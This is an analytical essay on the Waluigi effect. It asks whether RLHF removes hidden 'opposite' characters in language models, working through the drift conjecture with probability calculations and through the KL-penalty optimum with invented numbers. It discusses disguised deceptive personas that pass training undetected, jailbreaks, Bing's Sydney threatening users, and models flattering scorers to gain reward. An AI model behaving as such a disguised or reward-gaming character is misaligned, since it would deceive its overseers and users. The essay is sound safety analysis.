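# Does post-training undo the simulator picture behind the Waluigi effect?

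## What does the Waluigi effect claim, and what does it assume?

The Waluigi effect is a proposed tendency of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the proposal, training a model to show a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Nardo (2023) set out the idea in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)* on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The post appeared a few weeks after users had got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to threaten them. The names come from Nintendo's Mario games, where Waluigi is the scheming counterpart of Luigi. A "luigi" is the character that training aims for, such as a polite and honest assistant. Its "waluigi" has the opposite traits, so it is rude and deceitful.

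Nardo's argument depends on a view of what a language model is, which came from experience with models at an early stage of training. Chatbots are trained a good deal more after that stage, and most of the dispute about the effect is over whether the view still fits them afterwards.

### How a predictor of text becomes a chatbot

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁…wₙ, the model returns a probability for each possible next token, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ). In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of public text and adjust its parameters to reduce its prediction errors. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the loop that generates text from these predictions, in which a program draws one token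 from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it works poorly for conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the base model Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and some facts about the calendar of 2009. The output looks like scraps of a web page, the kind of text the model learned to continue.

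Post-training is all the training that comes after this. Lambert sorts it into three methods. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. They then train it on human preferences, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. The newest method rewards the model for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and a plainer name is outcome-based reinforcement learning. Given the same half-sentence about 2006, the post-trained model Tülu 3 405B replies that Bush was president, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

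Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main form of training on preferences, and it is the form that Nardo wrote about. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models that have benefited from it. Developers begin with a model that they have fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They collect people's judgements of its responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to turn a prompt and a response into a score. Then they let the language model write responses, score them, and adjust its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and pushing too hard on a stand-in produces responses that score well without being good. As a brake, developers add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the distribution that the model started with.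 With the notation of *OpenRLHF* (2024), a description of a software framework for this kind of training, the quantity that training pushes up is roughly

reward(x, y) − β · log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π_RL the model in training, π_SFT the fine-tuned model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. A response that has become twice as probable as it was at the start costs β · log 2. So RLHF never optimises for reward alone. It pulls the model towards high scores while tethering it to a starting point that came mostly from pretraining.

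### The simulator picture

People wrote most of the text in pretraining, and predicting it well requires some understanding of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing for months. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce that ending reliably, a model must represent what David wants and what Linda does not know.

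The simulator picture generalises from cases like this one. It holds that a language model continues text by simulating the processes, including characters, that could have produced it. The picture comes from "Simulators", a 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name janus, and both Shanahan's group and Marks's group credit the essay. janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that move under those laws. The same laws govern honest and dishonest people, and studying either doesn't reveal a character that belongs to the laws themselves. On this view, it is a mistake to ask what the model itself believes or wants, but one can ask that about any of the many characters it can write.

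*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives the picture a rough mathematical form. Let X stand for any process that might generate text: a chess commentary, a physics forum, a bad screenwriter. The processes include ones that never occurred, and Nardo's example is Magnus Carlsen playing chess against Queen Elizabeth II. The model has a prior P(X), a starting weight for each process, which depends on the training data, the network's architecture and the training algorithm. A prompt then changes the weights in what she calls a roughly Bayesian way. Each process keeps its prior weight multiplied by the probability that it would have produced the prompt, and the next token comes from the weighted mixture:

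μ(next token | prompt) ∝ Σ P(X) · X(prompt) · X(next token | prompt), summed over all X

A single prompt can shift the weights a long way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are only two processes, a reference site with a prior of 0.99 and a page of jokes with a prior of 0.01, and the prompt is the question "What's brown and sticky?" Say the reference site produces that line once in a million lines and the joke page once in a thousand. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.00000099 and 0.00001, so the joke page now holds about 91 per cent of the weight, and the model will very likely answer "a stick". Nardo uses the same riddle to argue that even a perfect model of the internet would give this inaccurate answer, since a stick is not sticky, and that more computing power would not change this.

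Shanahan and colleagues use the word "superposition" for the weighted set of characters that fit the text so far. They illustrate it with a game of twenty questions in which a player asks a chatbot to think of an object. The chatbot doesn't choose one, but generates answers that agree with its earlier answers, and each answer rules out some objects. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think of characters in the same way, with the conversation narrowing the set without the model ever settling on one.

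On this account, a prompt works by ruling out kinds of text that don't fit it. Nardo gives the example of a prompt about Alice, a smart, honest character who sits in the Bodleian Library with an online encyclopaedia. This tends to improve the answers, because characters described that way on the internet tend to be right. Another character, Jane, has an IQ of 9000 and a computer without limits, and this makes the answers worse. Only fiction describes people like that, often bad fiction, where geniuses make mistakes whenever the plot requires it. Adding an opening sentence that says the story is true doesn't help, because the model processes that sentence as more text. Nardo borrows the philosopher Jacques Derrida's line that there is no outside-text, meaning here that nothing in the prompt stands outside the story and can guarantee that it is true. Her later argument depends heavily on this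 point. If a description of a character is only evidence about what sort of text this is, then so is a rule that the character has to follow.

Shanahan and colleagues apply the simulator picture only to the base model, before any reinforcement learning, although several of their examples come from commercial chatbots. Nardo makes no such restriction, and names ChatGPT and Bing's Sydney at the outset. Marks and colleagues, writing at Anthropic three years later, deliberately extend the picture to post-trained models. Developers can already get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model by showing it a few sample dialogues (one early prompt used fourteen). Marks and colleagues think post-training refines that character, the Assistant, without changing the overall picture, but they are unsure how complete this account is.

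### Nardo's definition and the anti-croissant chatbot

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo defines the effect as the claim that after someone trains a model to satisfy a desirable property P, it is "easier to elicit the chatbot into satisfying the exact opposite". She presumably means easier than before the training, though she does not state the comparison.

Her worked example uses only a prompt, with no training. To make a chatbot that is against croissants, someone writes the start of a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees and jeers at France. Alice then tells him that he loves bacon and eggs, and Bob says a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot. The user's question becomes Alice's next line, and the model writes Bob's reply.

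If this dialogue opened a novel, a reader might well suspect a dystopia in which Alice polices what people eat for breakfast and Bob, who has learned to say the right things, will lead an uprising by the last chapter. The dialogue could also come from an advertisement or a romantic comedy, in which case Bob may sincerely dislike croissants. Because the text so far fits both readings, the model generates Bob's next line from a mixture of two characters who have behaved identically up to this point: a sincere Bob, the luigi, and a secretly pro-croissant Bob, the waluigi. A waluigi that acts exactly like the luigi until something triggers it is a disguised waluigi, and much of Nardo's case concerns this kind. She notes that he is more rebellious than evil.

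A prompt can illustrate a claim about training because, in the simulator picture, both shift weight among the available characters. Nardo lists fine-tuning, RLHF and prompt engineering together as sources of the pressure that selects a character. Treating prompting and training alike is a substantial assumption, because a prompt changes only the model's input, whereas training changes its parameters and may therefore change which characters the model can write at all.

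### Three explanations

Nardo gives three reasons to expect the effect and calls them one explanation in three forms. They differ more than that suggests.

She starts from the fact that rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum that forbids talk of pink elephants is probably one where somebody has talked about them, and a country with a law against motorbike gangs probably has motorbike gangs. A model of internet text will learn this pattern and apply it to new rules, so telling Bob he must never eat a croissant raises the probability of a story in which he does. This argument does not depend on fiction, and it is easy to believe of a base model. It applies most directly to rules written in the prompt. RLHF can train a model away from rudeness without ever showing it a sentence that forbids rudeness, and then there is less basis for predicting a violation from a rule.

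The next explanation is about cost. Nardo treats a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its sign and strength. In her sketch of ChatGPT, politeness gets a strong positive value (+0.8) and racism a strong negative one (−0.7), with weaker values for being smart, liberal in politics and averse to deceit. The traits are intricate concepts and take a lot of information to specify, while a sign takes a single bit. She puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that produces a given thing:

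K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it takes 40 bits to pick out the luigi from scratch and about as many to pick out the waluigi. Once the luigi is in place, reversing five signs to get the waluigi takes at most five more bits, because the developers have already supplied the rest.

Nardo then amends the argument. She thinks program length matters less inside the model than −log₂ P(X), the improbability of a character under the model's own prior, so a character with a prior of one in 1,024 counts as ten bits. This changes the argument more than she acknowledges. On the first measure, the waluigi is simple almost by definition, because "the same, with every sign reversed" is a short instruction in any language. On the second, it is simple only if the model gives a fair probability to a polite character turning out rude, which a short description does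 not guarantee. A model could represent politeness and rudeness as opposite ends of one scale and still give the rude end almost no probability. The sign-flip argument therefore gives a reason why the opposite character might be only a small change away, but leaves open how often the model makes that change.

Her last explanation comes from the study of plots. Stories pair protagonists with antagonists, and a reader who has met one can guess the other by inverting their traits. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and want a family, and then Cruella de Vil arrives, who hates dogs and wants fur. A model trained on many stories can make the same guess. But Cruella is a separate person, and Roger does not become her. The pairing therefore predicts only that an opposite character will become likely somewhere in the scene. A chatbot writes only one side of a conversation, so it takes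 a further step to conclude that its own character will turn into the opposite. The croissant story supplies that step because its hero is secretly a rebel.

### Four claims, and what each one needs

The definition covers only part of what Nardo goes on to argue. Her post runs together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit.
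2. Conversations drift into the opposite character. Nardo offers this as a tentative conjecture that waluigis are attractor states, on the ground that one rude line rules out a reliably polite character while no number of polite lines rules out a disguised one.
3. RLHF fails to remove waluigis, since disguised ones earn the same scores as the luigi, and it may make matters worse.
4. Many jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse, work by summoning the waluigi.

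Claim 1 assumes the least. It concerns behaviour, which researchers could measure without assuming anything about characters. It could also be true simply because a model that has learned to tell polite text from rude text, in order to produce polite text, has most of what it needs to produce rude text. Nardo's arguments from rules and from plots do require the simulator picture to survive post-training, because both describe what a model infers about the story it is in. Her argument that a character's opposite takes little extra information to specify requires only that the trained model represents traits in a form whose signs are easy to reverse.

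Claim 2 requires much more. A chatbot can collapse into its waluigi only if post-training has left a mixture of characters in place and the model still reweights that mixture as the conversation goes on. The reweighting must also favour the waluigi, which doesn't follow from the first two conditions.

Claim 3 relies on the simulator picture to describe both what RLHF acts on (a population of characters, some of them in disguise) and what remains afterwards. A weaker claim, which doesn't involve characters, is that training on responses does not directly correct behaviour that never appears in those responses. A critic of the simulator picture can accept this weaker claim without accepting that there are waluigis.

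Claim 4 is that jailbreaks work by summoning a waluigi. Everyone agrees that jailbreaks have worked on post-trained models, but this explanation assumes that the trained model still had a waluigi among its possible characters. Claim 4 therefore also needs the simulator picture to hold after post-training.

Nardo's conclusion is much stronger than her definition. She writes in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that, if her theory is correct, RLHF is an "irreparably inadequate" solution to the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and is probably making a catastrophe more likely. This conclusion rests mainly on claim 3. Claim 2 makes it more urgent, because a hidden opposite is less alarming if ordinary conversations seldom reach it. Claim 1 alone falls far short of the conclusion, even if it is true, because developers might fix or tolerate a model whose bad behaviour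 is somewhat easier to elicit. In the comments, one reader called the conclusion extreme and objected that a model should not show the effect at all if RLHF has stopped it from behaving as a simulator. Someone replied that this was the crux, but denied that RLHF stops a model from behaving as a simulator.

The comments contain early versions of all three objections that critics now make. The first is that reinforcement learning collapses the many characters into one, so a post-trained model has no opposite left to bring out. The second is that Nardo states the effect too loosely for any experiment to count against it. The third is that simpler explanations, without an opposite character, account for jailbreaks just as well.

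## Would a pure simulator drift into the opposite character?

Of Nardo's four claims, the drift conjecture would matter most to ordinary users, because it needs no attacker. If it holds, anyone who talks to a chatbot for long enough will end up talking to its waluigi. It is also the easiest claim to check on paper. If the simulator picture is exactly right and post-training has changed nothing, whether the model's mixture of characters drifts is a question about probabilities. Readers of Nardo's post worked out much of the answer in the comments.

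### The asymmetry argument

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo again uses the example of the anti-croissant Bob, a mixture of a sincere luigi and a disguised waluigi. Some lines, such as a declaration of love for croissants or a decision to join the rebellion, are likely from the waluigi and very unlikely from the luigi. Because the waluigi has some of the weight, the mixture has some chance of producing such a line at every step. Once it does, the luigi's weight drops to almost nothing, and Nardo argues that it never recovers.

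The reverse cannot happen, because a disguised waluigi would also write every line that the luigi writes. Bob could denounce croissants a thousand times and still be pretending. Nardo concludes that waluigis are attractor states, and that the longer a conversation runs, the more likely it is to end in one.

The asymmetry is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, as the commenter leogao pointed out under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. A process that has some chance of falling into a trap at every step may never fall in, if that chance shrinks fast enough. Here the chance does shrink. A polite line can't rule out the waluigi, but it is slightly more probable coming from the luigi, who always writes polite lines, than from the waluigi, who only usually does. Every polite line therefore shifts some probability to the luigi and makes a rogue line less likely at the next step. leogao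 thought the argument worked only if the luigi started with zero probability, which assumes what Nardo wanted to prove.

Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, put numbers on this. Let the luigi always write "A", let the waluigi write "A" or "B" with equal chance, and give each of them half the weight at the start. An "A" is twice as probable from the luigi, so each one doubles the odds in the luigi's favour. After n of them in a row,

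P(waluigi | n A's) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

The waluigi's weight goes from a half to a third, then a fifth, then a ninth, and after ten lines it is 1/1025. The chance that the next line is a "B" is always half of that weight. To find the chance that "B" never appears, multiply the chances of getting through each step:

3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 × 17/18 × … = 1/2

So the conversation turns with probability 50 per cent, however long it lasts. Drawing each line from the updated mixture gives the same odds as tossing a coin once, at the start, to choose which character writes every line. If the toss picks the luigi, "B" never appears. In general, the chance that the waluigi ever shows himself cannot exceed his weight at the start of the conversation.

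Chris van Merwijk reached the same result using two programs, one that prints random bits and one that prints only zeros. A Bayesian reasoner who sees a long run of zeros becomes steadily more confident that the second program printed them, although the first could have done so too. Van Merwijk noted that the argument would therefore fail for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every program that might have produced the data. Nardo conceded that her original argument had been "sloppy".

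Her follow-up post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, states the general rule that the argument broke. If a model updates perfectly and has the whole conversation in its context, the expected change in each character's weight is zero. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. In Hebbar's example, the first line is an "A" three times in four, which lowers the waluigi's weight from a half to a third, and a "B" one time in four, which raises it to one. The average of those outcomes, weighted by how often they occur, is still a half.

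This also explains the original post's remark that its argument is "formally connected" to the asymmetry of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity on which the KL penalty in RLHF is built. The divergence is the average evidence that text from one source gives against another source. Text by Hebbar's luigi gives one bit per line against the waluigi. Text by the waluigi gives infinite evidence against the luigi on average, because half the lines are a "B" that the luigi could never write. A single "B" therefore rules out the luigi, while evidence against the waluigi builds up gradually. But the divergence measures how fast the evidence arrives and has no bearing on which of the two is more likely to be present.

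### What a short memory changes

Tom Shlomi offered a way to save the conjecture, and Abram Demski made a similar argument. Both started from the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the model can no longer use the oldest text or any evidence in it.

In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo treats the whole system as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Each state is a full window of text, and each step adds a token at the end and deletes one at the beginning. Suppose the window holds 2,048 tokens, all zeros, and the model keeps adding more zeros. Its input is the same at every step, so nothing changes for it between the 5,000th zero and the 5,001st, or at any later one, though a person watching may hope for a change at some round number.

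If Hebbar's two characters are put into a window of ten lines, the luigi can never have more than ten lines of evidence in his favour, so the waluigi's weight never falls below 1/1025. The chance of a "B" at each step therefore never falls below 1/2050, and a conversation whose window is already full of "A"s will produce a "B" after 2,050 further lines on average. Shlomi added the assumption that a waluigi who has written a "B" has no more reason to pretend and writes "B" from then on. Every later window then contains a "B", and the luigi's weight stays at zero. Under these assumptions the drift conjecture is true. Nardo's follow-up contains a similar toy model, with friendly and unfriendly tokens, which in the long run always ends on a page of only unfriendly ones.

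How long the run has to be depends on how often the waluigi slips. If he slips with probability s on each turn, the window holds k turns, and the two characters start level, then the average wait from a window full of polite turns is

wait = (1 + (1 − s)⁻ᵏ) / s

which gives these figures, in turns:

| Chance of a slip per turn | Window of 10 turns | Window of 100 turns | Window of 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
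| 50% | 2,050 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | about 2 × 10³⁰¹ |
| 1% | about 210 | about 370 | about 2.3 million |
| 0.1% | about 2,010 | about 2,100 | about 3,700 |

A waluigi who slips half the time is easy to tell from a luigi, so a hundred polite turns all but eliminate him, and the wait for him to appear becomes extremely long. If he slips once in a hundred turns, a hundred polite turns reduce his weight only from 50 per cent to about 27, and he then appears after about 370 turns. A waluigi who slips even less often keeps nearly all his weight but takes thousands of turns to appear. For any window, the average wait is shortest when the waluigi slips a little more than once per window. With equal starting weights, that wait is about 3.6 times the length of the window. If the waluigi starts with a weight of one per cent, it is about 270 windows.

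These waits apply only to forgetting. A waluigi can also show himself before any text has dropped out of the window, and in Hebbar's example most of the risk falls in the first few lines. But the total early risk can't exceed the waluigi's starting weight. Only forgetting can push the total past that limit, and forgetting can't begin until the conversation is longer than the window.

In 2023 that condition was easy to meet. Nardo's follow-up lists GPT-4's window as 32,768 tokens, or about 110 turns at 300 tokens a turn, and earlier models had much less. Windows have grown a great deal since, and *You Exist In The Long Context*, an essay on what models can do with long inputs, describes a dramatic increase within a year and a half. Ten times GPT-4's window would hold more than a thousand turns, and few people talk to a chatbot for that long in one sitting. The rescue does nothing for a conversation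 that fits in the window, so the limit from Hebbar's example applies again. Nardo expects longer windows to make absorbing states "stickier", because more text in view leaves the model less uncertain about which character is writing. That must also hold for polite text, so a long window would keep the luigi in place for longer, just as it would an exposed waluigi.

Shlomi had a broader version of the rescue that does not depend on the length of the context window. He expected most imperfections in a model to favour the waluigi, because many small updates are harder to track than one large one. For example, a model might give a thousand polite turns less weight than they deserve, even with all of them in view, but give a single insult its full weight. This could be true of a real model with a very long window, but it does not follow from the algebra. Establishing it would require measuring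 how well models use long inputs.

The figure of 1/1025 favors the conjecture because it is calculated as if the oldest line in view were the first line of the conversation. A model trained on passages from the middle of long texts could have learned that a waluigi who had been talking for a thousand lines would very probably have given himself away already. Such a model would assign him a lower weight, and the wait would be longer, though still finite.

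### Whether the change is permanent

The rescue also needs Shlomi's assumption that an exposed waluigi never goes back to writing "A". This fits poorly with Nardo's original post, which explains that politeness is weak evidence because rude people are "sometimes rude and sometimes polite". Suppose that Hebbar's waluigi keeps writing "A" or "B" with equal chance after its first "B". With a window of ten lines, the luigi regains its weight once the waluigi writes ten "A"s in a row, because the last "B" has then dropped out of view. On average this takes 2,046 lines, and the next "B" comes 2,050 lines later, so the conversation spends about half its time with the waluigi exposed and half with the luigi's weight restored. A short memory erases evidence against the luigi as readily as evidence for it, so it favours the waluigi only if the waluigi never returns to "A" once exposed.

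Whether a rude line rules out the luigi depends on the text the model has learned from. One commenter objected that fiction is full of good characters who pretend to be bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Villains also reform. A model that has read such stories should allow for some chance that a rude character is decent underneath. Nardo accepted that these double agents exist in the mixture but guessed that their share was small. She added that a double agent would still be deceptive and give out forbidden information, so a return to friendly manners would not bring back the character the developers wanted. Her second point is fair, but it changes the conjecture. The original claim was that the chatbot's behaviour turns and does not turn back, which does not describe a character who is friendly again and merely suspect.

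Another reader expected that the attractor either did not exist or would mostly go away as models trained on more conversations with helpful AI assistants. In early 2023 there were few such conversations on the internet, so a model had to predict an assistant's behavior from stories about people and robots. Given enough examples in which an assistant stays polite and corrects itself after small lapses, a simulator would learn that this kind of text does not follow the rules of fiction. This objection accepts the simulator picture but attributes drift to the training text, which developers could change. The same reader was annoyed that the internet now also contained many transcripts of Microsoft's chatbot misbehaving.

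Nardo later took a milder view, writing in a reply under the post that turns to the waluigi "aren't inevitable", because a conversation can also fall into other states that are hard to leave, such as repeating one word forever. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* goes a little further and says that waluigis are neither the only absorbing sets nor the most likely ones. For example, a model that has written "the dog and the dog and" several hundred times will very probably carry on. The remaining conjecture is that waluigis are one of several kinds of state that are hard to leave, and that a model with a limited memory is biased towards characters who can be identified from a short stretch of text.

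### What Sydney showed

Nardo's other evidence came from Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. She pointed to a collection of conversations in which the chatbot became rude, rebellious or threatening. In one, a request for *Avatar* showtimes turns into a quarrel about what year it is. She reported that the chatbot never became polite again in any of these examples, as one would expect if waluigis were attractors.

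The collection is too weak to support that conclusion. People shared these conversations because the chatbot turned hostile, so the collection doesn't show how often that happened, and conversations in which it recovered were probably less likely to be shared. Many of the exchanges also end soon after the outburst, so they are weak evidence that the hostility was permanent. If a hostile chatbot had a 5 per cent chance of calming down on each turn, about 77 per cent of transcripts that stopped five turns after the outburst would still show no recovery.

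Some readers also disputed the description. One called the Bing examples a mixed bag and doubted that chatbots stay in the waluigi state. In this reader's informal tests, ChatGPT gave one harmful answer to a jailbreak, then behaved as usual at the next request. Another thought a user could return Sydney to friendly behavior by congratulating it on having fooled its makers into thinking it was hostile. Neither tested this systematically. Measurements of drift in 2026 models are much better evidence on the general point than anything that survives from those weeks.

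Even if Sydney's hostility did persist, it could be explained without a disguised waluigi. Angry exchanges in ordinary text tend to stay angry, and a good predictor of text will continue one in the same tone. Users also wrote half of every conversation. The rule that weights stay level on average applies to text the model draws from its own mixture, not to lines added by a person who argues, taunts or asks about forbidden subjects. The program inserted fresh web pages into the prompt as well, so the text could change in ways the user did not see. Microsoft had also given the chatbot a list of hidden rules, which users extracted. Some commenters blamed the instructions to resist manipulation for its aggression, and the repetitive format of the rules for its repetitive style. If the rules caused the hostility, that would support Nardo's argument that rules suggest their own violation, but hostility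 would then be likely from the start of a conversation, without any drift.

The writer Gwern Branwen suspected that Sydney was an advanced model that OpenAI had licensed to Microsoft without the RLHF that went into ChatGPT, and that Microsoft had rushed it out to get ahead of Google. He thought Microsoft had probably fine-tuned it on some sample dialogues and little else. The developer Simon Willison passed on this guess in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, a short note of 19 February 2023. Branwen later added that this had been confirmed, but at the time it was an outsider's speculation, and other readers still assumed that Sydney had been through some RLHF.

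If Branwen was right, Sydney was close to a pure simulator, which makes it a fairer test of the drift conjecture than ChatGPT. Nardo had also suggested in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that RLHF might be making chatbots worse, and that this would explain Sydney's behaviour. But as one commenter replied, if Sydney had little or no RLHF, its behaviour isn't evidence that RLHF makes chatbots worse.

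## Does reinforcement learning remove hidden opposites or spare them?

Apart from citing Sydney, Nardo argues mainly that RLHF fails to remove waluigis because they can score as well as luigis. In the croissant story, an insincere Bob knows that the breakfast police are watching, and confessing would break the genre, so he denounces croissants as diligently as a sincere Bob would and earns the same scores. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo concludes that RLHF "selects for the waluigi along with the luigi".

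She adds that RLHF might be making chatbots worse. This is a separate claim, because training could leave every disguised waluigi in place without making any of them stronger. Readers argued about both claims in the comments, mostly without mathematics, but a short formula resolves much of the disagreement.

### What could strengthen a character that never shows itself?

A commenter called cfoster0 objected that RLHF might stop a model from behaving as a simulator, and thought the argument about RLHF was by far the weakest part of the post. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, denied that RLHF has this effect. He also thought it almost certain that some deceptive characters get good feedback during RLHF and would still be dangerous to have in a model.

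cfoster0 answered that good feedback is not enough. Imagine a character who acts like the luigi until one day he defects and rants about toaster ovens. He would get good feedback too, and nobody worries about him. Either he never appeared during training, or he never wrote anything that set him apart from the luigi, so he never received a reward that the luigi did not also receive. For RLHF to make the problem worse, something in the training has to strengthen deceptive characters relative to the luigi, and cfoster0 asked what that causal path was.

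RLHF rewards the secret rebel and the toaster-oven man equally. The only reason to worry more about the rebel is that a base model starts with more weight on him, because human writing contains many secret rebels and very few people who snap over kitchen appliances. That difference comes from pretraining, though RLHF may fail to correct it.

One defender of Nardo's argument described a scenario instead of a causal path. In it, RLHF starts with a thousand characters and kills off the ones that behave badly, and the others see this and become deceptive to survive. Roman Leventov, another commenter, objected that no such population exists. He argued that training updates a single network, which holds something like one set of beliefs ("99% I'm Luigi, 1% I'm Waluigi"), and that each small step changes those beliefs smoothly.

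Leventov's objection defeats the second half of the picture. A character can't watch what happens to other characters, because it exists only in the text that the model writes as that character. The first half is more defensible, because training could shift weight away from badly behaved characters even if they are only parts of one distribution. Another reader illustrated this with an example in which Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser (the villain of the Mario games) each start with a third of the weight, and RLHF removes Bowser without affecting the other two. Luigi and Waluigi then have half each, so their shares have grown but are still equal.

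Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued that RLHF works against waluigis as a class. By definition, a waluigi is more likely than the luigi to stray from the behaviour developers want. A character that strays more often scores worse on average, so training lowers the weight of all waluigis, though some less than others. This argument is sound if the waluigi sometimes strays during training. But Nardo's disguised waluigi strays only when a trigger appears, and the training conversations may never contain it.

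### The optimum under a KL penalty

To see who is right, it helps to know exactly what RLHF would produce if it worked perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave the answer the year before Nardo's post appeared. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to a response y, and r(y) for its reward. The distribution that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

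π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies the result to AI agents, sets it out again. Training pushes up the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), that average equals

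−β × average of log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ] = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

The term β log Z doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

The formula matches the simulator picture's rule for prompts, except that the evidence is the reward instead of the prompt. This favours Hubinger's reply to cfoster0. If the starting model is a mixture of characters, the ideal result of RLHF is the same mixture with different weights, and nothing in the mathematics makes it stop being a simulator. This result depends on the KL penalty. Korbak and his co-authors show that without the penalty, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, which is an extreme loss of variety.

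An example with invented numbers shows what happens to hidden characters. Suppose that at the start of each training conversation, or episode, the model in effect draws one of three characters. It draws the luigi 70 per cent of the time. It draws a leaky waluigi, who misbehaves in half of his episodes, 25 per cent of the time, and a disguised waluigi, who never misbehaves in training, 5 per cent of the time. A good episode earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0. With β = 0.2, every good episode has its probability multiplied by exp(5), about 148, and every bad one by exp(0), which is 1. Before dividing by Z, the weights are

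- luigi: 0.70 × 148.4 = 103.9
- leaky waluigi: 0.125 × 148.4 + 0.125 × 1 = 18.7
- disguised waluigi: 0.05 × 148.4 = 7.4

Dividing each of these by their total, 130, gives the β = 0.2 column below. The other columns show a stronger penalty, which holds the model closer to its starting point, and a perfect filter, which removes every bad episode and leaves the rest alone.

| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | Perfect filter |
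|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi | 70% | 76.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Leaky waluigi | 25% | 18.6% | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| Disguised waluigi | 5% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Bad episodes | 12.5% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0% |

The training cuts bad episodes from one in eight to about one in a thousand, but the disguised waluigi's share rises slightly. There is still one disguised waluigi for every fourteen luigis, as there was at the start. More training of the same kind would not help. Repeating the process from the trained model has the same effect as halving β, and even a perfect filter leaves the disguised waluigi at 5.7 per cent.

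Nardo is therefore right that RLHF fails to remove a perfectly disguised waluigi. She is also right that RLHF selects for it, but only in the sense that its share rises along with the luigi's. cfoster0 is right that this gives the waluigi no advantage over the luigi. It doesn't follow that RLHF makes things worse, since the combined share of both kinds of waluigi falls from 30 per cent to about 20.

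Pope's argument also holds, and the formula shows how far it goes. If a waluigi misbehaves in a fraction m of his training episodes, training multiplies his odds against the luigi by

1 − m · (1 − exp(−1/β))

With β = 0.2 this is nearly 1 − m, so a waluigi who strays half the time loses about half of his weight relative to the luigi, while one who strays once in a thousand episodes loses about a thousandth. Training lowers the weight of every waluigi who ever strays, as Pope argued, but it barely lowers the weight of the ones Nardo worried about.

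Developers could also catch more waluigis by training on longer conversations, except for any whose trigger never comes up. A waluigi that slips on one turn in a hundred will slip in only 1 per cent of single-turn episodes, but in 63 per cent of episodes that last a hundred turns. If a single slip loses the whole reward for an episode, training on the hundred-turn episodes reduces the waluigi's odds against the luigi to a little over a third of what they were, while training on single replies reduces them by 1 per cent.

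The table also suggests a possible source of the idea that RLHF teaches characters to deceive. The disguised waluigi's share of the total waluigi weight rises from a sixth before training to more than a quarter afterwards. The average waluigi becomes more deceptive, although no character has learned anything, because training removed more of the ones who gave themselves away. The leaky waluigi changes in a similar way. He used to misbehave in half of his episodes, but what is left of him misbehaves in fewer than one in a hundred, so he is now hard to tell from the disguised one on the training conversations. Whether he is still the same character depends on how we choose to define characters, since the formula applies only to responses.

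### When scores differ

Under this formula, RLHF can make matters worse if people or the reward model slightly prefer the waluigi's responses. The waluigi's odds relative to the luigi then rise by a factor of exp(d/β), where d is the difference in average reward (assuming that each character's rewards don't vary). A weaker penalty, meaning a smaller β, makes this factor larger. With β = 0.2, an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.6, and an advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by 12.

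Such preferences are plausible. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. They also cite two prominent RLHF projects in which human scorers agreed with each other only 68 and 72 per cent of the time. A character who flatters the scorer or sounds overconfident could well score higher than an honest one.

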